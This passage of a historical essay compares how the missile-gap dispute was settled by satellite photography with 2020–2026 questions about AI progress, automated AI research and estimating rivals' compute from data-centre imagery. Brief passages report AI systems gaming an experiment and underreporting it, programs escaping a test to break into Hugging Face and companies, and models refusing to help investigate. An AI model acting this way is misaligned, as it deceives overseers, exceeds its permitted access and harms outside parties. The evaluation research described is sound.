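The satellite photographs were much less sharp than the U-2's. On the first mission, the smallest detail analysts could make out was typically 20 to 30 feet across, so a truck would have been a speck at best. They could still see railway spurs, forest clearings and groups of buildings. The U-2 had already given them close views of Tyuratam, the Soviet test range, so they knew how launch pads were likely to be laid out and could look for similar sites in the satellite photographs, which covered much of the country.

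The first film contained no direct evidence of missile deployment. In December a second successful mission photographed Plesetsk, which analysts already suspected was a launch site. Only 12 of the programme's first 30 missions, from 1960 to 1962, were productive.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

The R-7 was hard to hide. According to the June 1961 estimate, each rocket needed enough fuel to fill at least five large rail tank cars. A launch site also needed assembly buildings, heavy lifting equipment and a railway spur to carry everything in. The agencies estimated that each site would take 18 to 24 months to build. Analysts could look for sites along the railways instead of searching all of Siberia, so a committee that chose targets for the cameras listed stretches of railway among its highest priorities.

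A simple calculation shows why coverage mattered so much. Suppose the Soviets had *n* finished launch complexes (groups of launchers with shared buildings) scattered at random along the railways, and good photographs covered a fraction *c* of the routes. The chance that all the complexes were outside the photographs is

(1 − *c*)^*n*.

In June 1961 the majority thought there were probably 10 to 15 complexes. The table compares 12 complexes with 2, starting from the assumption that the two are equally likely.

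| Share of railways covered | Chance of seeing none if there are 2 | Chance of seeing none if there are 12 | Remaining belief in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (U-2, to June 1960) | 78% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% (all sources, September 1961) | 25% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With the U-2's coverage, a search that found no missile sites should have made someone doubt that a large force existed, but it still left about a one in four chance that it did. If the search had covered half the railways and found none, a large force was almost impossible. Even if analysts missed half the sites that were in plain view, that greater coverage would leave the chance at about 5%, which is still low.

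The Soviets would not have placed their sites at random, and might have chosen regions that were often cloudy. In June the Air Force's intelligence chief argued that secrecy and poor coverage explained the lack of evidence. He listed more than 20 suspected areas beyond the six he was fairly sure of. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". Only a search of the whole country could have disproved a forecast defended this way.

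Some officers in the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, went further and showed photographs of barns, monasteries and medieval towers that might have missiles inside. Kaplan replied that a missile in a tower would still need supplies and a command post, and the photographs showed neither nearby.

Satellite film from the summer of 1961 showed launch complexes, but those that analysts could identify were unfinished. The agencies' September estimate, which the CIA released with its satellite papers, lists three confirmed complexes under construction and a possible fourth. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, would have eight launchers and would not be ready until early 1962. The complexes' simple pads, which trucks would serve, seemed designed for the smaller missile that the Soviets were still testing.

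These discoveries also showed that the search was working, because the analysts had spotted two places, of the four, that nobody had previously suspected. This gave them more reason to be confident that they would have noticed other complexes in good photographs, and they judged it "extremely unlikely" that they had missed any in those photographs.

The photographs closed the missile gap mainly by showing how little there was outside Plesetsk, the one place where the Soviets had deployed the R-7. At Plesetsk, analysts could see large support areas and housing for thousands of people, but clouds and poor images kept them from confirming any launchers until 1962. They allowed for two to four there.

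### Penkovsky and the September estimate

American intelligence also had a source inside the Soviet military. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in military intelligence, first met American and British officers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge missile force when there was practically none, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

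Penkovsky was right, but three weeks later the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. In a footnote to the June estimate, they mentioned a secret report that dismissed claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk". Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, conclude that Penkovsky's word alone was not enough. He was passing on what senior officers had told him, and a new source who tells his country's enemies not to worry might be a plant. His documents were more useful than his opinions because analysts could check them against other evidence.

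The photographs gave the agencies a reason to believe him. In early September the panel of outside experts met again and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. On 21 September the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted little growth over the next few months.

The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with so few missiles. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and it seemed natural to suppose that he had the weapons to support his threats. Historians at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library say instead that he was aggressive partly because he was weak and hoped to hide it.

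The new evidence also improved forecasts, because construction gave early warning of how many launchers would be ready in a year or two. In August 1960 the CIA had favoured a forecast of 400 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 700 and the Army and Navy 200. In September 1961 the majority expected 75 to 125 for the same date, and the actual number was 91.

### Telling the public, and Khrushchev

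John F. Kennedy had warned of the missile gap during his 1960 presidential campaign. On 6 February 1961, about two weeks after taking office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that he saw no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The story caused an uproar, and Kennedy said it was too early to tell whether there was a gap. McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies had not yet reached his conclusion. Their latest forecasts for that summer still ranged from about 50 to 200 Soviet launchers.

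The government did not keep the September estimate secret for long. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the loudest in warning of the gap, wrote in The Washington Post that the Soviets had well under 50 missiles. On 21 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, confirmed the news officially when he told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first.

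Naftali argues that the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. It told the world that the Americans knew Khrushchev had been trying to frighten them with missiles he did not have. According to Soviet records, he told his colleagues that the United States would start exploiting its superiority. He decided to put pressure on the Americans around the world rather than back down while he waited for better missiles. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the US government seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedys had a secret channel to him.

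The argument is plausible, but the effect of the speech is hard to separate from that of the weakness it exposed. Khrushchev already knew he was behind when Gilpatric spoke, and he could have read in Alsop's column that the Americans had found out. The speech added public humiliation and gave allies and neutral countries reason to fear Soviet missiles less. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. He might have sent the missiles even if Gilpatric had said nothing.

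Under the bargaining model from the 1990s, the photographs should have made agreement easier, because both sides now had similar estimates of Soviet strength. But Khrushchev had benefited somewhat from the American error, and when it ended, he looked for another way to gain the same advantage.

### What the error cost

The mistaken estimates helped start a build-up that gave the United States about 1,000 intercontinental missiles. According to Bird and Bird, the government began or sped up about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once after the Soviet launches of 1957.

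The mistaken estimate does not account for all 1,000 missiles, because the government continued the build-up after learning that the estimate was wrong. Naftali recounts that Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many when the Soviets had fewer than expected. The answer was partly political and partly that the Soviets might start a large programme at any time, which could leave the United States behind in four years. Photographs could not rule this out, because they showed only what the Soviets had already begun to build.

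Kaplan notes that the American build-up may have led the Soviets to build more missiles, though others believe they would have done so anyway. If he is right, the forecast of a large Soviet force helped to create one, though later than the analysts had expected.

In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara blamed emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon for creating the myth of a missile gap, which he said had done great harm. Kennedy replied, to laughter, that he had been one of those who spread it. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy asked for a study of how it had happened.

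### Why observation was enough

American officials learned how many launchers the Soviet Union had without building or testing anything that resembled a Soviet missile force. Soviet leaders already knew the number, so the Americans only had to discover it. In 1950, by contrast, no photograph could have shown whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

The launchers were also visible from above, because an R-7 complex was too large to hide in a cellar as a government could hide a warhead. Analysts can now estimate a rival's computing power from satellite images of its data centres for the same reason, but those images don't show what the researchers inside have discovered.

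Finally, the photographs covered enough of the country that the absence of more launch sites in them was evidence that few existed. One clear picture can prove that a site exists, but proving that there are few requires good pictures of most places where others might be. This condition took the longest to meet. The dispute lasted four years because nobody had looked in enough places, even though the Soviets knew the number all along and the sites were always visible from above.

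The earlier episodes met these conditions to different degrees.

| Question | Did anyone already know? | Was there a trace that outsiders could detect? | Was coverage wide enough for absence to count? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would an implosion bomb work? (1945) | No | None before the test | Irrelevant, since there was nothing to find | The Trinity test |
| Did the Soviet Union have an atomic bomb? (1949) | The Soviets, once they had tested it | Radioactive debris | Fairly good for explosions in the open air, poor for factories | The Soviet test, which American aircraft detected |
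| Could anyone make a hydrogen bomb? (1950–1952) | No | None before the test | Irrelevant, since there was nothing to find | The Mike test |
| Could a Soviet rocket reach orbit? (1957) | The Soviets knew most of the answer from their August flight | A radio signal from orbit | Not needed, because one satellite was enough | The launch of Sputnik |
| How many long-range missiles did the Soviet Union have? (1957–1961) | Yes, the Soviet leaders | Large launch sites near railways | Not with the U-2; yes with Corona by September 1961 | Satellite photographs, with support from Penkovsky |

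With both the Soviet bomb and Sputnik, other countries learned what the Soviets could do by observing a test. The Soviets themselves could not be sure that their bomb would work until they tested it on 29 August 1949, and the Americans then found out by detecting the radioactive debris. Before Sputnik, the Soviets already knew that their rocket was powerful enough, and everyone else learned this when it put the satellite into orbit.

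One set of radioactive filters or one radio signal was enough to establish that something had happened, so the Americans did not need wide coverage in either case. They needed it for the missile gap because they were trying to establish that the Soviet Union had not deployed a large missile force, which was much harder.

### Would building more American missiles have answered the question?

Building American missiles helped analysts understand Soviet ones. Without Atlas, they would have known much less about how many tests a missile needs, how long a launch site takes to build and how many workers it requires. Someone might therefore object that the United States could have dealt with the missile gap as it had dealt with the hydrogen bomb, by building its own weapons.

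But this experience could only show what a Soviet force would look like if there was one, not how large it was, which depended on what Khrushchev had decided to spend. It could even mislead. Atlas entered service in 1959 as soon as it was ready, and anyone who expected the Soviets to do the same with the R-7 would have predicted hundreds of launchers. Building another 500 American missiles in 1960 would have changed the balance of power, but it would not have helped Washington learn whether the Soviets had 4 launchers or 200.

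The United States could have made the number of Soviet launchers less important by building more missiles that were hard to destroy. According to the June 1961 estimate, the Soviets would need several thousand launchers to have a reasonable chance of destroying the protected missile sites the United States planned to have from 1963. Missiles on submarines would be even harder to destroy. Once these forces were ready, an error of 100 in the count of Soviet launchers would no longer decide whether the United States could strike back.

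That was a good reason to protect American weapons, and a government that cannot learn its rival's strength may have no better choice. But the Americans still would not know how many missiles the Soviets had. Protecting the weapons also took years and a great deal of money, and Khrushchev could respond by building more missiles, which would have changed the number the Americans were trying to learn.

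## 2020–2026: questions about AI that building has settled

Several arguments about artificial intelligence have ended the way the argument about the hydrogen bomb did, when someone built a system and tried it. By contrast, photographs could settle the argument over the missile gap because the Soviet launchers already existed. Most of the AI systems are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast amount of text.

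### Three disputes and their results

In 2019 language models could write plausible paragraphs, but developers usually had to retrain them for each new task. Researchers disagreed about whether a much larger model would pick up new tasks without retraining or would only write better. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Given a few examples of a task, it could often do the task without retraining. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums they had tested and found only 17, so the model wasn't simply reproducing memorized answers.

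GPT-3 settled the question about retraining but not the vaguer one about general ability. Sceptics could point to its elementary mistakes, and nobody had agreed beforehand what a model must do to count as generally able, much as there was no agreed definition of a hydrogen bomb in 1953.

A later dispute was whether language models could learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model attempts a maths problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. There were good reasons to doubt that this would work well, because a model that almost never gets the answer right has almost nothing to learn from, and training can reinforce faulty steps that reach the right answer by luck. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained this way. On a difficult American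 maths competition for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

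Mathematicians can check a published proof without trusting the company behind it, just as radio operators could pick up Sputnik's signal without trusting the Soviet government. But a proof does not show how its author found it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Their dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves, but not whether the theorem is true.

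### Which way the forecasters erred

Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open maths problem? | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | September 2026 |
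| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

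Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. If a model's score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would double it again to 8%, though it is tempting to expect 6%.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They underestimated its capabilities more than its economic effects.

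Correcting for this by predicting faster progress in every new forecast would be risky. American officials thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was years further off than it was, and a decade later they expected far more Soviet missiles than the Soviets built.

### Can AI do AI research?

The question with the largest consequences, whether AI can take over most of the work of AI research, is still open. If it can, each generation of models could help build the next one faster.

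*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested part of this question directly. Epoch's researchers chose a training technique that other scientists had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a technique of their own. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

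Neither model came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and after correcting for this and excluding improper gains, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its own.

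The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly recreating the published technique, but it fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles.

A failure like this should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will take over most AI research within two years. Today's models might have an 80% chance of failing Epoch's test if that is going to happen, and a 95% chance if it isn't. A failure would then lower the person's estimate only to 46%, while a success would have raised it to 80%.

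The failure of one hydrogen bomb design was likewise weak evidence about designs nobody had thought of. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a result about one model goes out of date much sooner. A score also provides more information than a failed bomb test, because scores can rise from one model to the next long before any model succeeds. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

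### Evidence from inside a company

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for signs of automation in the pace of Anthropic's work. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

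A doubled pace is further from full automation than it may sound. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. In the simplest model, AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, so the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. A speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to do about 40% of the work, while a tenfold speed-up would require 90%.

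This fits with what METR found about the work itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

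Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher.

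The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

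The policy allows either basis. Acting on an expectation makes sense because, if the danger begins when automated research succeeds, a company that waits for proof will start its precautions late. Truman also ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs before anyone knew how to make one. But outsiders are even less able to check a company's expectations than its results.

Better tests may not soon settle whether AI can automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities this research requires are also getting harder to measure. The word "automate" is as ambiguous as "feasible" was for Norris Bradbury in 1945, since it can mean anything from writing code for a researcher to running a laboratory without one.

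### From o1 to R1

Rivals can start to imitate a success as soon as they hear of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. R1 did about as well as o1 on the same mathematics competition. OpenAI had disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, but it kept the details secret and hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a paper on its method and released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone can run and study it.

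The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test its own bomb, but its engineers had to find uranium and build reactors, while DeepSeek already had chips and a strong model. DeepSeek had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so the 130 days don't measure how long it takes to copy an idea from scratch. DeepSeek's researchers may have learned from OpenAI's news only that they were on the right track. That could still have been valuable, since they tried two more elaborate methods that did not work, according to DeepSeek's paper.

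The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits the public reaction, which included a one-day fall of almost $600 billion in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value. It also fits the kind of evidence available, because people anywhere could test the model without trusting DeepSeek. But the Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a closer comparison, because Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 matched something an American company had already done.

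As with Sputnik, some of the alarm went beyond what R1 had shown. The training cost that commentators emphasized, below $6 million, covered the final training run of the model R1 was built on but not the research that came before it. One good model was also poor evidence of how many more its makers could afford to train or run.

### Knowing that it works and copying it

American officials instead attribute the speed of Chinese progress to distillation. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model but does not need to know how it was trained.

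DeepSeek's paper gives a rough idea of how much distillation, or training on another model's outputs, adds to knowing the method. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model using only reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had produced R1, and it solved 47% of the competition problems. A model of the same size trained on examples from R1 solved 73%. Distillation requires someone to have built a model like R1 first, so it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

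In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

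The Chinese reply does not contradict the American charge, because a standard technique could account for most of the catching up. It is as hard to establish how much the technique contributed as it is to establish how much time Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. R1 is weak evidence for the strongest American claim, because OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, which limited what anyone could copy from it, and other developers have since used DeepSeek's published method.

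Followers in both periods learned from several sources, which the table sets side by side.

| What a follower obtains | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| News that something works | The bombing of Hiroshima | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| A published account of methods | The Smyth Report | DeepSeek's paper on R1 |
| Products to study | Debris from bomb tests | A model's answers, used for distillation |
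| The design or the finished thing | Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb | R1's published parameters |

The two periods differ most in the last row. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium before it could use Fuchs's information, while anyone with enough computers could run R1 on the day DeepSeek released it. Information about a method is less complete than a released model. In Epoch's trial, models with information about the published technique still could not match its results.

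### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and collects the main objections to the comparison. These are that AI has uses throughout the economy while a nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose, that private companies lead AI's development, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that no event like Hiroshima has brought governments to agree about its dangers.

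The most important difference for questions of feasibility is that AI has no single event that settles them, as a detonation did for nuclear weapons. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% the following September, but AI did not become good at mathematics on any particular day. Two governments could watch the same scores rise and disagree for months about whether anything decisive had happened. A solved problem such as Navier–Stokes comes closest to a demonstration, but it shows only that AI can do that kind of mathematics.

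A company could also keep a success secret. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 depended on other countries detecting a nuclear test. Training a model able to do the company's research would produce nothing like the debris that reveals such a test, and the company might prefer to use the model quietly. Even METR, which worked inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

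Once a company releases a model's parameters, its rivals can learn far more from them than they could from a distant nuclear explosion. Hatz notes that such releases have no direct nuclear parallel and may weaken attempts to control AI by controlling chips. A country that could not afford to train a model may still be able to run one that has been released.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, partly because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is included in the review, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's. Rival teams would then remain close behind the leader. The short interval between o1 and R1 is consistent with this, though DeepSeek's earlier work means R1 need not have depended on a leak.

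### Could there still be a decisive threshold?

Some people expect one advance in AI to shift the balance of power as suddenly as the atomic bomb did. They usually mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race for superintelligence but set out what the argument for racing requires. Superintelligence would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening retaliation. Rivals who saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.

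Steady progress so far does not rule out the first condition. If a country six months ahead of its rival automates its research and the rival does not, a doubled pace would put it 18 months ahead after a year, measured at the old pace. A tenfold pace would put it more than nine years ahead. This could happen without any single day resembling a detonation. METR's finding of a doubled pace is the best evidence that such a process might have begun, and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the calculation assumes that the rival copies nothing, which the history of R1 makes doubtful.

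The second condition is harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence completely effective. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining appears at the start of this history, replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

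The Trinity test settled whether implosion would work, but building an AI system would not settle whether it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. An exercise might show that the AI could find submarines, but a government could not test it against the deterrent itself without risking the retaliation it hoped to prevent.

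## 2025–2026: what rivals can learn about each other's AI without building it

An AI company knows how many chips it owns and how well its unreleased models perform, but its rivals cannot find out by building more AI of their own. Satellites settled the question of the missile gap because Soviet leaders already knew how many launchers they had, the sites were visible from above, and the photographs eventually covered enough of the country. Only some questions about a rival's AI meet these three conditions.

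| Question about a rival | Does anyone already know? | Trace that outsiders can detect | Could a search find nothing and settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does it have? | The owners | Cooling equipment, generators, power lines | Partly, for very large sites |
| How good is its open-weight model? | Anyone who tests it | The model itself | No search needed |
| How good is its best unreleased model? | The developer | Very little, apart from leaks | No |
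| How did it train its models? | The developer | Papers, leaks | No |
| Has anyone stolen its models? | The thief, and perhaps nobody else | Usually none | No |
| Will its next models automate AI research? | Nobody | None yet | No, since there is nothing to find |

### Measuring data centres from above

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A large data centre therefore needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses such images. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help its researchers tell a data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The power that the computers can use is

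computer power = heat removed per unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing this figure by the power needed to run each chip gives the number of chips. Because chips differ in speed, the researchers convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical speed.

The method works well when the researchers identify the equipment correctly. At a Google site in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

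Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt. But according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. By August 2026 the site had grown to 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world.

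In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined one of the largest data centres in China. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, has built data centres in three zones at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. To find out which were running, they checked satellite images for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured ghosting that appears around fans when the blades are moving. Three of the four buildings showed such signs.

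They estimate that these three buildings hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could be from 3% to 13%, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Much of the uncertainty is about what is inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, a figure reported for the whole district.

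Two sites are too few to compare two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. But chip production also suggests that China is behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Sales figures also limit what China could be hiding. A secret site as powerful as Colossus 2 would need almost 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, the main type at Horinger, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. This doesn't rule out a secret site with Nvidia chips, or many small secret sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%), and most of the sites in it are American. Epoch AI also warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.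 Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

Photographs also don't show who is using the computers. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

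Anyone can now publish this kind of evidence, which was impossible during the missile gap, when Eisenhower could not tell Congress about the U-2. The images of Horinger were for sale, and other groups do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, for example, examines sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

### What a released model reveals

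Outsiders can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, with questions its developer has never seen, and can also use it for their own work. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, reports that after two OpenAI programs escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American models refused to help investigate the intrusion. Hugging Face's security team therefore used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines.

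But a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the security specialist Carlos Perez points out that China has unreleased models, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. American companies have them too. Suppose the best public Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one. If American companies' unreleased models are three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are one month ahead, the true gap is nine months. If those leads are swapped, the gap is five months.

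Leaks sometimes supply some of the missing information. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's head, Liang, discussed the company's computers and training in detail. It compares his statements with technical papers and supply-chain data, much as the CIA had to compare Oleg Penkovsky's reports with other evidence.

Security is harder to judge than performance, because even the owner may not know how secure its systems are. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own tests and found that its model Claude had broken into three real companies. According to Cain, two of them did not know until Anthropic told them. A developer could likewise be unaware that someone had copied its model, and its rivals would learn even less from outside.

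### Is China's AI a new missile gap?

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows down, because he thinks it misjudges what China can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, had earlier compared fear of China's AI to fear of the missile gap. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) criticized exaggerated warnings of an "AI gap" and cited the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake. If one country fakes an advance, a rival might spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

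The estimates of computing power support Vagle, and so does the construction visible now. The same kind of evidence gave the best forecasts of Soviet launchers in 1961. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, only about 8% of the 1,824,000 it projects for Colossus 2 a year earlier.

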